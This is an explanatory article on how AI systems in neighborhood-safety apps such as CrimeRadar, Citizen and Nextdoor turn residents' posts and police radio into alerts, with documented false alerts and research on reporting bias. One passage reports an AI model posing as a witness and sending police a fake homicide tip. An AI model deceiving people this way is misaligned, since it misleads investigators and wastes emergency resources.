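# How AI systems should weigh and verify crowd-sourced safety reports before amplifying them

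## What neighborhood-safety apps collect and what AI does with it

Neighborhood-safety apps are phone apps that warn people about crime, fire and other danger close to home. Some warnings begin with a resident who heard a bang or saw a stranger at a door, and others begin with police radio. Each starts as a report, meaning an unchecked claim about an event or a person. People used to choose which reports to pass on. AI systems now do part of that work and also write the text that everyone else reads. An AI system that condenses reports, posts or radio traffic into text for other people is a summarizer.

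Amplification means showing a claim to more people, or more prominently, than its author did. The claim might appear in an answer to a user's question, as a dot on a map, at the top of a feed, or in a push alert, which shows up on a phone even if its owner hasn't opened the app.

An AI alert system can make two kinds of error: false alarms, which are alerts about events that did not happen, and misses, which are real events it sent no alert about. False alarms frighten people and take up emergency staff's time. A dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, Massachusetts, said in *Local police chiefs weigh in on pitfalls, benefits of AI scanner apps* (Hoffman, 2026) that residents who call to fact-check an app can tie up dispatchers. Misses matter because early warnings can help. STRV's *Empowering Citizen with AI for Smarter Emergency Response* credits the Citizen app with getting people out of burning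 buildings and helping to find kidnapped children. STRV is a contractor praising its own client, but an early warning could plausibly get people out of a building.

### Four apps and their reach

Nextdoor is a social network that groups its members by neighborhood. They post safety warnings, but also recommendations, things for sale and events. Nextdoor (2026) counted 22.9 million weekly active users in the second quarter of 2026, its highest figure yet, and more than 110 million "verified neighbors", a label that applies to the members and not to what they post.

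Citizen has a narrower focus, mapping nearby incidents, sending alerts about them and inviting users at the scene to stream live video. The company launched it as Vigilante in 2016, and Apple banned it from the App Store a day later amid concern that it would encourage users to fight crime themselves. It took its present name in 2017, according to Claims Journal (2019). STRV reported over 15 million downloads and a presence in more than 60 cities. Citizen is especially popular in New York, where it has over 3 million subscribers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Expands Public Safety Communications* (2025).

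Neighbors is an app from Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. Users post about package thefts and break-ins, often with footage from their own doors, and Ring does not display their names. According to Consumer Reports, police forces that work with Ring can ask users for video through a feature called Community Requests. BuzzFeed News, in an older article, put the app's audience in the millions.

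CrimeRadar, the newest of the four, uses emergency radio as its source instead of a neighborhood forum. Its software transcribes the radio traffic, summarizes it and maps the result. The Shib Daily, in *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* (2025), relayed figures of over 2 million users and 700,000 downloads in one month.

Download counts overstate how many people use an app. AppGoblin, a third party, estimated in May 2026 that CrimeRadar's Android version had 2.6 million installs but only about 324,000 monthly users, or one for every eight installs. It also estimates that Citizen's iPhone version has roughly 1.3 million monthly users. But user counts can understate how far an alert spreads. Hoffman found that people post CrimeRadar's summaries to Facebook whether or not anyone has verified them, so an alert can spread through a town where few residents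 have the app.

### Three kinds of raw material

A resident's post shows only that someone with an account wrote certain words at a certain time. Photographs and video add evidence. For example, a doorbell recording can show that a man stood on a porch at 9:40, but not why he was there. Companies moderate posts, but moderators may not be checking whether they are true. According to Comparably's *Citizen FAQs*, an undated copy of Citizen's help pages, a moderator checks each user's report for breaches of the terms of service before it appears, so a false report that was polite and gave a good location would pass.

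Dispatch audio is radio traffic between emergency dispatchers and crews, and it often relays what a caller said before anyone has checked it. A clear recording establishes that a dispatcher sent a crew to a place, when, and for what kind of call, but not that the reported incident happened. There may not have been a caller. *Community Surveillance Apps*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, says that microphone networks that listen for gunshots have also triggered alerts on apps like Citizen.

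EFF argues that scanner traffic should be treated as a journalist treats a tip, as the start of a possible story. That is right for the first transmission, but later descriptions from an officer who has arrived and seen the scene deserve more weight. A system that keeps only the opening call discards the best evidence on the channel. Relying on that call is hard to avoid when alerts go out early. Citizen's App Store description warns users that they may hear of a crime in progress before the police respond, and therefore before anyone could have confirmed it.

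Apps that depend on police radio will also miss events where police encrypt their transmissions, so a lack of alerts in those places is not evidence that nothing happened. *It Creates a Culture of Fear* (Mother Jones, 2019) reported that police in Washington, DC, had begun encrypting their radio, partly to stem misinformation. Police in Longmont, Colorado, also encrypt theirs, according to *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* (Firehouse).

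Safety apps also copy or license text from elsewhere, such as news headlines, social media posts and other apps' alerts. Citizen collects news headlines alongside scanner traffic and users' posts, according to Hell Gate's *The Adams Administration Is Now on the Citizen App*. A copied post shows only that the words appeared on another site. Its value as evidence depends on its provenance (the record of where the claim came from, when it was made and who passed it on). Copying tends to remove that record.

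Reports can also pass from one app to another. Samdesk, a company that sells real-time crisis alerts, collects Citizen's data feeds and its users' posts, and supplies safety alerts to Nextdoor. One excited caller's report could therefore appear on the radio, then in Citizen, then in a Nextdoor feed. A reader who saw it in both apps might reasonably but wrongly count two sources.

Official posts are different because an agency publishes them under its own name. New York City has run its own account on Citizen since July 2025, and Citizen's *Verified Partnerships for Safer Communities* page describes a channel that lets selected police and fire agencies alert users directly.

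### What the AI features do

Nextdoor introduced Alerts in July 2025 as part of a redesign. The feature covers weather, traffic and other local safety concerns, and the app colors each alert green, yellow or red by level of risk, according to Axios' *Nextdoor reboots app to power daily life*. The first suppliers were Samdesk, The Weather Company and PowerOutage.us; the traffic app Waze and the US Geological Survey joined later. By December, Nextdoor had delivered 3.7 million alerts (Nextdoor, 2025). That total includes storms, road closures and power cuts, and doesn't show how many alerts were about crime. An alert about a shooting may rest on what one person heard, but it arrives in the same format as an earthquake alert based on seismometer readings.

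Two other Nextdoor features draw on members' conversations. Faves condenses them into AI-written recommendations, such as for electricians or family hikes. Ask, which Nextdoor (2026) presented in August, draws on nearly fifteen years of these conversations to answer questions, and it can reply in a thread when a neighbor's question goes unanswered. Neither feature is a crime alert, but Nextdoor wants Ask to become the place where people find out what is happening nearby, and it could retrieve an old warning.

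Citizen has moved furthest toward publishing first and checking later. The help pages on Comparably describe trained analysts who decided case by case which 911 incidents to show. By August 2025, according to three sources in 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*, AI was writing alerts and sending them out before any employee had seen them. Only after the alerts reached users did staff add context from later radio clips and remove private details, and they found plenty of mistakes. Citizen has commercial reasons to hurry, since it sells corporate security teams a radio-monitoring service that it says delivers alerts up to 45 minutes ahead of traditional systems.

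CrimeRadar's checks are mostly automatic, as a spokesperson described them to Hoffman. Software verifies addresses, and AI systems screen the posts. Human reviewers see only particularly sensitive incidents, such as those involving children. The app automatically removes posts that get enough negative feedback from users, and staff correct or take down a post when an agency points out a discrepancy. TownTalk Labs' App Store listing, *CrimeRadar by TownTalk*, states that the content is not verified information. Fire and Safety Journal Americas reported in *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* that a shorter disclaimer appears above each summary once a user opens the alert. Users therefore read the notification before they see that disclaimer.

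The method can work. On July 30, 2026, CrimeRadar posted a summary of a disturbance at a Greenfield convenience store, and its details matched what the police chief later told Hoffman, except for the time. The summary put the 9:32 call at 6:32 p.m., and that three-hour gap equals the difference between Pacific and Eastern time.

Ring uses AI to analyze images from its cameras. When a neighbor posts about a lost dog, Search Party has nearby outdoor cameras look for a match, and Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* page describes the same search for signs of fire. Consumer Reports notes that the scanning is on by default, though each owner decides whether to share what a camera finds. In January, Ring (2026) added Fire Watch to the Neighbors section, with wildfire information from the nonprofit Watch Duty. Android Authority's *Ring camera owners are getting some major upgrades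 in 2026* (2026) covered new AI alerts that tell owners about unusual activity. Unlike a summarizer, which condenses a report, Search Party uses the report to start a search for evidence, and that search involves many private cameras scanning the street.

### One report, from phone to push alert

A hypothetical case shows when decisions have to be made. On a Saturday evening in early July, a resident hears five sharp cracks from the direction of the mall but sees nothing. The sounds could be gunshots or fireworks.

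Suppose there is gunfire near this mall on one evening in a hundred. This base rate, which is how often such an event happens at that kind of place and time, is the starting estimate before anyone considers a report. How much the resident's report should change that estimate depends on how often people there hear fireworks and write "shots", which could be often in early July.

At 9:41 the resident makes the first decision, how to word the report, and types "shots fired near the mall". "Shots fired" is a conclusion, whereas "five loud bangs, saw nothing" would have recorded what the resident experienced. "Near the mall" might mean the parking lot or a street half a mile away. No later step can recover the missing detail unless a person or the software requests it.

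The app then has to accept or reject the post and choose where to put the pin. Checking the address will catch a street that does not exist, but it cannot establish whether anyone fired a gun at the reported location.

Meanwhile the same resident has dialed 911. The dispatcher sends a car, since an unnecessary trip does far less harm than an unanswered shooting, and says something like "caller reports possible shots fired, area of the mall" over the radio. Software transcribes the transmission and classifies whether it describes an incident and, if so, what type. If the words "caller reports possible" are lost in this process, the result presents the caller's suspicion as fact.

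By 9:44 the system has a post and a radio clip that agree with each other. It can determine fairly easily whether they concern the same event, but it also has to determine whether they are independent reports, which is harder. Reports are independent when their authors each observed the event and did not learn of it from one another. Here one person is the source of both items, but neither text shows this.

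Next, the summarizer generates the wording. "Shots fired near mall" and "Caller reports possible gunshots near mall, police on the way" take up about the same space on a screen, but the first presents gunfire as fact and the second presents it as an unconfirmed report.

The system must also rank the alert, and it is easy to confuse an event's severity with the likelihood that it is real. Nextdoor's December 2025 announcement named severity as the test for a push notification, which makes sense for an earthquake that instruments have already measured. But severity is only how bad the event would be if it were real, so a single unsupported claim of gunfire scores as high as a confirmed shooting.

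A person or a rule then decides who receives the alert and how. It could appear in the feed, on the map, or as a push notification to every phone within a mile, roughly the radius that Claims Journal gave for Citizen's notifications in 2019. EFF fairly points out that people who listen to scanners tend to know they are hearing raw information, while a big red dot near home on a map looks like an imminent threat. The last decision before release is whether a person reviews the alert first. Waiting until an officer arrives would settle most of the doubt, but shoppers would keep walking out to their cars for another ten minutes, when a warning would be useful if the shots were real.

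Suppose the push alert goes out at 9:46 and the officer radios back at 9:58. If teenagers have been setting off fireworks behind the cinema, the alert was a false alarm. If there are shell casings on the ground, the alert was right, and a more cautious system that was still holding it back would have produced a miss. Either way, there is still a decision to make about how to report the outcome. Citizen now has a feature, Incident Resolution, that shows how an incident closed. Deleting the post would clear the map, but it would not by itself inform people who read the alert at 9:46 and never opened the app again.

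The post can resurface in October, when a newcomer asks a neighborhood assistant whether the mall is safe at night. The assistant finds "shots fired near the mall" from July, but no record of what the officer saw, and has to decide whether to include the post in its answer.

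## Where false alerts come from

Some alerts are false because the software mistook a word, date or place. Others accurately repeat a claim that was wrong from the start, such as a caller's mistake or a hoax. Comparing the alert with the original recording or post usually shows which happened, because a software error makes the two differ. If they match, only outside evidence could have exposed the error.

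Most of the documented cases began with radio traffic, and most of those involve CrimeRadar, but this is weak evidence about which apps or sources are least accurate. Police know what they transmitted and when, so they can quickly refute an alert drawn from their own channel, and they tend to do so publicly when it has frightened people. False reports from residents are harder to refute because nobody keeps a comparable record of what happened on their street.

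### Misheard and misread words

Speech recognition software picks the words that best fit both the sound and the language in its training data. Police radio is difficult on both counts because the audio is often muffled and officers use phrases that few other people do. Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, made this point in Hoffman's article, adding that developers have relatively little dispatch audio to train on, so somebody has to teach the system the vocabulary carefully. Accents may add to the problem. In *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*, a thread on a forum for radio hobbyists, the user Enforcer52 suspected that the app could not follow a Texas drawl.

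Citizen's AI turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident", according to 404 Media. The phrase is so unusual that a filter for improbable phrases might have caught it, and an employee reading the draft almost certainly would have. But at the time, Citizen's staff saw AI-written alerts only after users did. The same process also exposed people's names and license plates, which can happen even when the transcript is accurate.

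The case in Bend, Oregon, in December 2025 was more complicated because a transcription error seemed to confirm a real but accidental alarm. An officer at Shop with a Cop, a holiday event where police take children toy shopping, accidentally set off a "man down" alarm, which usually means an officer is badly hurt. CrimeRadar's software transcribed the event's name as "shot with the cop" and sent out an alert. Residents searched social media and local channels to find out whether someone had shot an officer. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, investigated, and The Shib Daily relayed its findings. Tangermann's *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation* quotes a police spokesperson who worried especially about officers' spouses and families.

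A person listening to the clip would probably have caught the mistake. Athol Daily News described the recording as murky but clear enough to make out "Shop with a Cop". CrimeRadar admitted "serious transcription issues" to BBC Verify and apologized. It said it had upgraded its audio processing and would let agencies and residents submit corrections.

The upgrade did not end errors of this kind. On April 10, 2026, CrimeRadar reported a shooting at an elementary school in Mount Vernon, Missouri. In *Statement from CrimeRadar regarding false report at Mt. Vernon Elementary School* (DeLay, 2026), which the county sheriff published, the company admitted that its software had transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at". Officers use the original phrase when they arrive at a location, to ask a dispatcher to log them as out of the car. The school has around 320 students, and Audacy's *AI system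 erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids* described panic among their parents.

Some residents questioned the alert, listened to the audio and checked with official sources. CrimeRadar said its system corrected the alert and stopped distributing it once users flagged the error. The company also said it had strengthened its checks on incidents involving schools and firearms. The sheriff praised the company for admitting the mistake.

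Seventeen days after the Mount Vernon alert, the police chief in Orange, Massachusetts, radioed for a cruiser to verify that a particular person was at Town Hall. CrimeRadar's summary turned the person's name into "shooter at Town Hall". Somebody posted the summary on social media, and a dispatcher in neighboring Athol alerted the police chief there, who called Orange to ask about an active shooting. CrimeRadar's spokesperson told the Athol Daily News that the report had not met the app's "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents", and that neither users nor police had sent feedback about it.

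A shooter in a town hall seems high-stakes. A rule written narrowly around schools would explain the gap, but CrimeRadar did not say that its new rule was limited in this way. Two police chiefs knew that the report was false, yet the company received no correction from either department, so an app cannot treat silence from users and agencies as a sign of accuracy. One call to the Orange police before publication would have shown that the report was false, as Athol's call did afterwards.

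Errors can also enter when a system summarizes a transcript. Boulder dispatchers use "fire rider" for a firefighter who rides in an ambulance to care for a patient. According to Firehouse, CrimeRadar apparently took this for "firefighter" and reported that a firefighter had gone to the hospital after a medical emergency. The summary added that "the firefighter's condition was not disclosed". A fire department spokesperson said that none of its firefighters were injured that day. A glossary of local terms would probably have prevented the first mistake. The added sentence is a separate mistake, since it imitates a news story and implies that somebody was withholding information. A system could catch such additions by requiring every statement in a summary to match specific words in the transcript.

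The harm can also fall on one person. On May 28, 2026, CrimeRadar labeled an "officer assist" call in Park Rapids, Minnesota, a "sex crime", according to a local man's complaint. Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation* (2026), a summary of local reporting, says that by the man's account he had shouted at a relative's eight-year-old stepson to get him out of the water at a park. Ground News' *Case involving Park Rapids man shows dangers of AI crime apps* notes that police filed no charges. The man said he had become afraid to walk his dog, and he complained to the state attorney general's office. If the call was an "officer assist", as he claims, keeping the dispatcher's category would have avoided the accusation. The alert stayed up for two weeks, CrimeRadar's normal display period, so it may simply have expired.

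All of these errors made a harmless or ambiguous event sound worse. That must be partly because people notice errors in that direction. If software transcribed "shooting at" as "show me out at", it would send no alert, and parents would have nothing to complain about. Nobody has published a list of such misses. A company that tunes its software only against the false alarms that reach the news could therefore miss more real emergencies without realizing it.

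### Training exercises that looked real

An accurate transcript of radio traffic can still produce a false alert if the speakers are running a drill. On January 30, 2026, some residents of Frederick, Colorado, received an alert about a "commercial blaze" downtown. Firefighters were simulating a building fire, and the app treated their radio traffic as a real emergency. A screenshot spread on Facebook, where someone in an office in the building replied that nothing was going on. The fire district could not confirm which app had sent the alert, though Firehouse found a CrimeRadar post describing a fire in downtown Frederick.

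That Facebook reply suggests an easy check, asking users near the reported location what they can see. Software can also look for the original dispatch, since a real fire normally begins with a call and an order sending crews to an address, while an exercise may have neither on the main channel. If crews announce at the start that they are training, software has to apply that announcement to later clips instead of judging each one separately.

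In Waco, Texas, an unnamed app reported that an officer had been hurt in a shooting, but the event was a police training exercise. KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* quotes the department's spokesperson as saying that the app had merged traffic from a back channel with traffic from the main one. This is worse than missing the context because it mixed pretend events with real police work. A system can compare the exercise with the main channel only if it keeps the two channels separate.

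Fire officials in Frederick responded by planning to train on a tactical channel (one that crews use to coordinate at a scene) that does not air publicly. It is essential that the public can't hear the channel, because training on a tactical channel can still cause a false alert. In the Enforcer52 thread, a volunteer who supplies radio feeds from Wright County, Minnesota, described a false alert that started this way. Messages about it kept arriving on the volunteer's scanner page for almost two hours.

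Some people in that thread defended CrimeRadar. The founder of the platform that carries the volunteers' feeds wrote that it had already removed sensitive channels, and another member reported hearing that it had blocked all police tactical channels. Blocking them should prevent some false alarms, but it may also cut off officers' reports of what they actually found at a scene.

### Old posts presented as new

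In the fall of 2025, Nextdoor sent a false alert about an active shooter at a federal facility in Boulder. Samdesk, the crisis-alert company described earlier, generates these alerts for Nextdoor. A police spokesperson told Firehouse that the AI had scraped information from an old online post. The post was about a past event, and Samdesk's system added the claim that it was happening now.

A screenshot of the Nextdoor alert reached Reddit, worried residents called the dispatch center, and police scrambled to find out what was happening. The alert was particularly upsetting because the city had seen a mass shooting at a supermarket in 2021 and an attack on Pearl Street just months before. Nextdoor said it regretted the distress and that its alerts go through a review system, with human oversight "as needed". It has since added checks for alerts about events such as mass shootings.

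The basic check is to compare the date of the original post with the time of the alert. The original date can be hard to find, because a scraped copy may carry only the date it was collected, and resharing an old warning gives it a new timestamp. A system that cannot establish when the event happened should not describe it in the present tense. It could also look for other signs of a current emergency. An active shooter at a federal building would normally produce a burst of new posts and radio calls, so a single post without them should raise suspicion, at least after the first few minutes.

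### Details from the wrong place

On December 9, 2025, CrimeRadar alerted users that someone had shot a 17-year-old in downtown Columbia, Missouri, at 7:13 a.m. Police said no such shooting had happened. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* reported that the app attributed the shooting to dispatches from three other counties, Randolph (north of Columbia), Jackson (in the Kansas City area) and Perry (in southeast Missouri). The app also cited a "Genevieve County"; Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County but no county by that name. KMIZ's *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025) listed the same places, citing the department's Facebook post.

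According to police, the system used recordings from elsewhere and attached them to Columbia. It is unclear from their account whether one of those recordings described a real shooting in another city or the software combined unrelated calls into a report of a shooting. Either way, including the teenager's age and the exact minute made the alert more believable but no more reliable. The police chief issued a news release that night, many hours after residents began reading about a shooting in the center of their city.

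Checking jurisdiction would have caught this false alert. Every radio feed comes from a known agency that covers a known area, so software can compare that area with the location in the alert. Because neighboring agencies help each other, the software should hold a mismatched alert for review instead of deleting it. But it should not place a shooting from a Kansas City dispatch in Columbia unless the speaker names Columbia.

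An alert can also give a location that has no source. In February 2026, CrimeRadar reported an apartment fire in Longmont, Colorado, but Firehouse found that the linked audio contained no location, and the city had received no reports of such a fire. The post later disappeared. The system could have avoided the error by not mapping an incident when nobody on the recording gave a location. CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports in the Longmont area that day, including accurate summaries of medical calls, a reported assault and a fire in a highway median. It replied that it was "constantly improving" its system.

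### False claims that software relays accurately

The checks on words, dates and places would not catch a convincing lie to a dispatcher. Lawrence County Record's *Mt. Vernon family 'swatted'* describes a hoax in the same town as the school alert. A caller claimed that someone had shot a girl inside a family's home, and police expecting a homicide pointed guns at the husband when he opened the door. No app is known to have sent an alert about it, but an alert based on a flawless transcript would still have been false.

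The response to that call also shows how easily one claim can look like several. Three agencies and an ambulance went to the house. On the radio, that activity might seem to confirm a killing, but every crew was there because of the same caller. The only new evidence came when officers found there had been no homicide. To avoid presenting a hoax like this as fact, a system has to wait for what crews find or label the report as a caller's claim.

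Published information is often not detailed enough to show whether a false alert repeated a caller's mistake or came from a software error. Police in Marion County, Ohio, warned residents about CrimeRadar in early December 2025 after a "shots fired" alert proved unfounded, according to KBIA. A caller may have mistaken another noise for gunfire and the app repeated the report accurately, or the software may have misinterpreted the call. The department complained that the app often provides misleading details, which suggests a software error, but only the recording could show which happened.

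A single alert can contain both kinds of error. In the hypothetical mall case, the caller may mistake fireworks for shots, and the software adds its own error if it drops the dispatcher's qualifier, "caller reports possible".

### What carries over to residents' posts

Typed posts avoid transcription errors, but a summarizer can still misread them, for example by turning the question "Did anyone else hear shots?" into the claim "residents report shots." The other errors also apply to typed posts. A resident may mistake a police drill or a film shoot for a real emergency. An old warning can resurface as though it were new, as happened in Boulder, the one case above that began with an online post. Software could also combine two posts about "the mall" even if they refer to malls in different towns.

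Accurately relayed false claims may well account for a larger share of false alerts from posts than from radio. Officers who reach the scene often report back over the radio, whereas a post may never get a reply from anyone who knows what happened. People can also fabricate evidence. In October 2025, OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) recorded a prank in which AI-made images of a homeless man led to calls to emergency services. *Fla. Man Arrested for Using AI Video to Fake Crime Involving Deputy* (2026) covers a man accused of using an AI-generated video to report a crime near a sheriff's patrol vehicle. Deputies exposed the fake by checking surveillance footage and finding visible inconsistencies in the video. An app that treated an attached image or video as proof would have accepted the false report in both cases.

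A report may come from an AI model rather than a person. An AI model posed as someone with knowledge of an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). An app that accepts text from any account could receive false reports in the same way. Confirming that each account belongs to a real resident would help.

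Putting a person in charge does not guarantee accuracy either. In May 2021, Citizen's chief executive pushed the company to offer a $30,000 reward for information leading to the arrest of an arsonist in Los Angeles. Citizen then relied on faulty information and identified an innocent man on its livestream. More than 800,000 users received notifications, according to Law Officer's *The Citizen Crime App Frames an Innocent Man*. The company should have confirmed the man's connection to the fire before broadcasting an accusation.

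### Diagnosing a new case

In early December 2026, police in Delmont, Pennsylvania, warned residents about alerts from the location-sharing app Life360 that described robberies, assaults and shots fired. WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026) quoted the police chief, who called the alerts "fictitious" and said it was unclear how or why the app was producing them.

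An investigator would start by asking Life360 for the source of each alert. If there is a recording or post, the investigator can compare it with the alert to see whether the wording changed. If the words match, the investigator would then check the date of the source and the town it concerns. A robbery from last year would point to stale material, and one from another town to a location error. If the date and town are also right, the investigator should ask whether the speakers were taking part in a training exercise, and then whether the original caller was wrong. If Life360 has no source, the software may have invented the incident.

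The police statement covers only incidents "reported to or handled by" the Delmont department, so another agency's records would still be worth checking. The same caution applies to a second CrimeRadar report in Orange, on May 11, 2026, about a crisis hotline warning of a possible shooting near East Main Street. The town's police chief found no matching call in the department's records, according to the Athol Daily News. Many towns have an East Main Street, so the call may have come from somewhere else, but nobody has shown that it did. Investigators need to save the original audio early because CrimeRadar's reports disappear from public view after two weeks, while screenshots of them can stay on Facebook for years.

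## Who reports, and who gets reported

Even if an app transcribed every radio call correctly and put every pin on the right street, its map would still be misleading, because it would show where people report danger, which may not be where most of the danger is. Some residents post about every loud bang, while others don't have the app. Residents also differ in whom they consider suspicious. A summarizer that treats the number of posts as the amount of crime passes both distortions on to anyone who asks about a neighborhood.

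### Why a count of reports is not a count of events

The reporting rate is the share of real events that someone reports. Once software has merged repeated reports of the same event, the number to expect from a given place and period is:

expected reports = (real events × reporting rate) + reports of things that were no offense

The last term includes honest mistakes, such as reporting fireworks as gunfire. It also includes accurate posts about lawful behavior, such as a man walking slowly past houses and looking at the numbers.

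The hypothetical mall has gunfire on one evening in a hundred, or 10 in 1,000. If residents post about gunfire on six of those 10 evenings, and mistake other noises for shots on another 24, posts appear on 30 evenings. A system that counted those evenings would estimate the base rate at three in a hundred, triple the true figure. If residents of a second mall with the same amount of gunfire post on only two of the 10 evenings, and mistakenly on three others, posts appear on five evenings. The first mall would then look six times as dangerous as the second. Its posts would also be less likely to be right, since there was real gunfire on 6 of its 30 evenings with posts, compared with 2 of 5 at the second mall.

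Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out a formal version of this for databases where people report harm, such as a vaccine's side effects or an unfair refusal of a loan. They split a group's reports into true and false ones and solved for the rate of real events. In simplified form:

rate of real events = (overall report rate − false-report rate) ÷ (reporting rate − false-report rate)

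At the first mall, the overall rate is 30 in 1,000, or 0.030. The false-report rate is 24 out of the 990 evenings without gunfire, or about 0.024. The formula gives (0.030 − 0.024) ÷ (0.600 − 0.024), which is about 0.01, the correct answer.

Dai and colleagues point out that a developer cannot work out the two rates from reports alone, so someone has to supply them. When events are rare, the false-report rate matters more. If a developer guesses that residents are mistaken on 20 evenings per 1,000 instead of 24, the estimate rises from 1 in 100 to 1.7 in 100. Guessing a reporting rate of 50% instead of 60% raises it only to about 1.2 in 100. A developer with a limited budget for checking should probably spend it first on finding out how often people report things that did not happen.

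### Seven times as many posts in Los Angeles

The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* compared posts on Ring's Neighbors app with residents' incomes and, in Los Angeles, with crime figures. The posts came from more than 870,000 that the researcher Dan Calacci had collected. The Markup's reporters matched the 2019 posts to census tracts, small areas with typically a few thousand residents, and sorted each city's tracts into ten income bands. In Los Angeles, the richest tracts had 3.5 posts per 1,000 residents and the poorest had 0.5.

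Police figures for car break-ins showed similar rates in all ten bands and no significant link with income. If break-ins are about equally common in rich and poor areas, a fair ranking would rate those areas equally, but ranking by posts makes the richest areas look seven times worse (3.5 ÷ 0.5). Residents there may report more of the break-ins that happen, post more about things that weren't offenses, or both, and the totals don't show which.

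Break-ins are a reasonable measure because many Neighbors posts are about them and a doorbell camera can often see the street. But the post counts cover every subject, and the police figures include only break-ins reported to them. If people in poorer areas are less likely to report break-ins, those areas had more of them than the figures show, and the sevenfold gap understates how misleading the posts are.

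The assault figures look more dramatic. Police recorded 2.4 simple assaults per 1,000 people in the richest areas and 8.7 in the poorest. There were about 1.5 posts per assault in the richest areas and 0.06 in the poorest, a gap of roughly 25 times. This comparison is less fair because most people don't use Neighbors to report assaults. A doorbell camera may never capture a fight in a bar or between acquaintances, and the victim has little reason to post about it. An area can therefore have few posts about package theft and many assaults, even if residents report every stolen package. The assault figures do show that an area with few posts isn't necessarily safe.

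Developers should not apply the Los Angeles ratio elsewhere. The Markup examined 25 cities and found that richer areas posted significantly more in four of them: Los Angeles, Phoenix, Fresno and Houston. It found no significant relationship in 13 cities, and in five, poorer areas posted more. Its test for significance was strict, so it may have missed a weaker link in some of the 13. Even so, a system that scaled down posts from rich areas everywhere would increase the error in the five cities where poorer areas posted more.

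### Alerts that describe no crime

The Los Angeles police also received Neighbors posts by email, which helps estimate the other term in the formula. Officers could opt in to automatic alerts, and Ring had told police that it forwarded only posts classified as crime. The Markup obtained 191,554 of these emails, sent between July 2020 and September 2022. They contained only 13,053 different alerts because a single post could go to as many as 60 officers. The Markup's *Accidental Spies* (2023) describes two posts that were emailed to 15 officers. Counting emails instead of posts would overstate the number of alerts about fifteenfold.

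The reporters drew a random sample of 1,000 alerts and reviewed each one three times. In more than 30%, neither the title nor the description included an act that is criminal under California law. Theft was the most common subject, at 38%, followed by suspicious behavior at 16%. Another 12% were about confusing events in the neighborhood, and 2% were about a lost person or pet. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the finding is reliable for Los Angeles in those two years.

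The 30% is the share of alerts that described no offense, even if every word in them was true. It isn't a rate of false reports, because the reporters judged only what the posts said. They counted a post about a stolen package as describing a crime even if the courier had left the package next door, and they didn't count a post about a stranger trying door handles even if the stranger was a burglar. Users choose the category for their own posts, so the label "crime" is only the author's opinion. A summarizer can make the same judgment from the text, and it should do so before it tells anyone how many crimes their neighbors reported.

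### Who gets reported

For *Amazon's Home Security Company Is Turning Everyone Into Cops*, staff at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, set their home address to Vice's Brooklyn office and read just over 100 Neighbors posts from December 2018 to February 2019. Most of the people whom users called suspicious were people of color, and 75% of the crime posts were about stolen packages.

This review is very weak evidence. It was small, covered two months around Christmas (when there are many packages to steal), and did not explain how the staff chose posts or judged people's race. It also had no comparison group. The five-mile radius included lower Manhattan and most of Brooklyn, where a large share of passersby are people of color, so a majority of posts about them may or may not be disproportionate.

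In one example, a video titled "6 gang members going to the roofs" showed six young people of color walking up a stairwell. Ring removed it after Motherboard asked about it. A summarizer that worked from the title would have reported a gang, though nothing in the footage showed that they were in one.

Calacci, Shen and Pentland (2022) did a much larger study, *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell*. They mapped public Neighbors posts across the continental United States and used regression to look for county characteristics that predict use of the app. They then examined Los Angeles in detail, analyzing post topics and running a survey experiment. They found that users actively framed the people in their videos as criminal and suspicious, and that a neighborhood's racial makeup had a significant effect on how much its residents posted. They also found "some evidence" that people use the app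 for racial gatekeeping, particularly in white neighborhoods that border non-white ones.

The phrase "some evidence" is suitably cautious, because a high posting rate along a boundary could reflect prejudice, more theft there, or more people passing through. CityLab (2018) described similar patterns in complaints to New York's non-emergency 311 line. Complaints were more common where two homogeneous areas met and in gentrifying neighborhoods, but the article noted that the data did not show who was calling or whom they were complaining about.

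Interviews can fill part of that gap. *The Digitally Defended Neighborhood*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, combined regressions on Neighbors posts with 65 interviews in a racially diverse suburb in central Texas. It found that posts were concentrated in diverse suburbs. In the interviews, online talk about safety merged car theft and stolen packages with rowdiness, children ringing doorbells and running away, and people simply being in public places. The suspects in this merged story were residents of color who rented apartments. An AI summary could easily do the same. If ten posts mention two thefts and eight people hanging around, "residents report thefts and suspicious people near the apartments" links the eight to crimes that nobody has connected them with.

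Such posts can also mislead a careful summarizer, because even an unbiased language model's summary would reflect residents' choices about whom to film and describe. A model may also add its own biases about when people should involve the police, a possibility that *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) examines.

### Does race change who calls the police?

The best large-scale evidence on unfounded suspicion comes from *Gentrification and Racial Distrust in Communities* (Ananthakrishnan, Hasan and Kumar, 2025), which draws on more than 39 million 911 calls from 14 US cities between 2011 and 2020. The proportion of calls asking police to investigate suspicious behavior that turned out to be "unfounded" rose as more non-Black residents moved into neighborhoods that historically had many Black residents. The relationship was stronger in gentrifying neighborhoods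 and in places with public spaces where residents were more likely to meet. The researchers found some evidence that it was weaker where there was Black leadership and public support for Black citizens.

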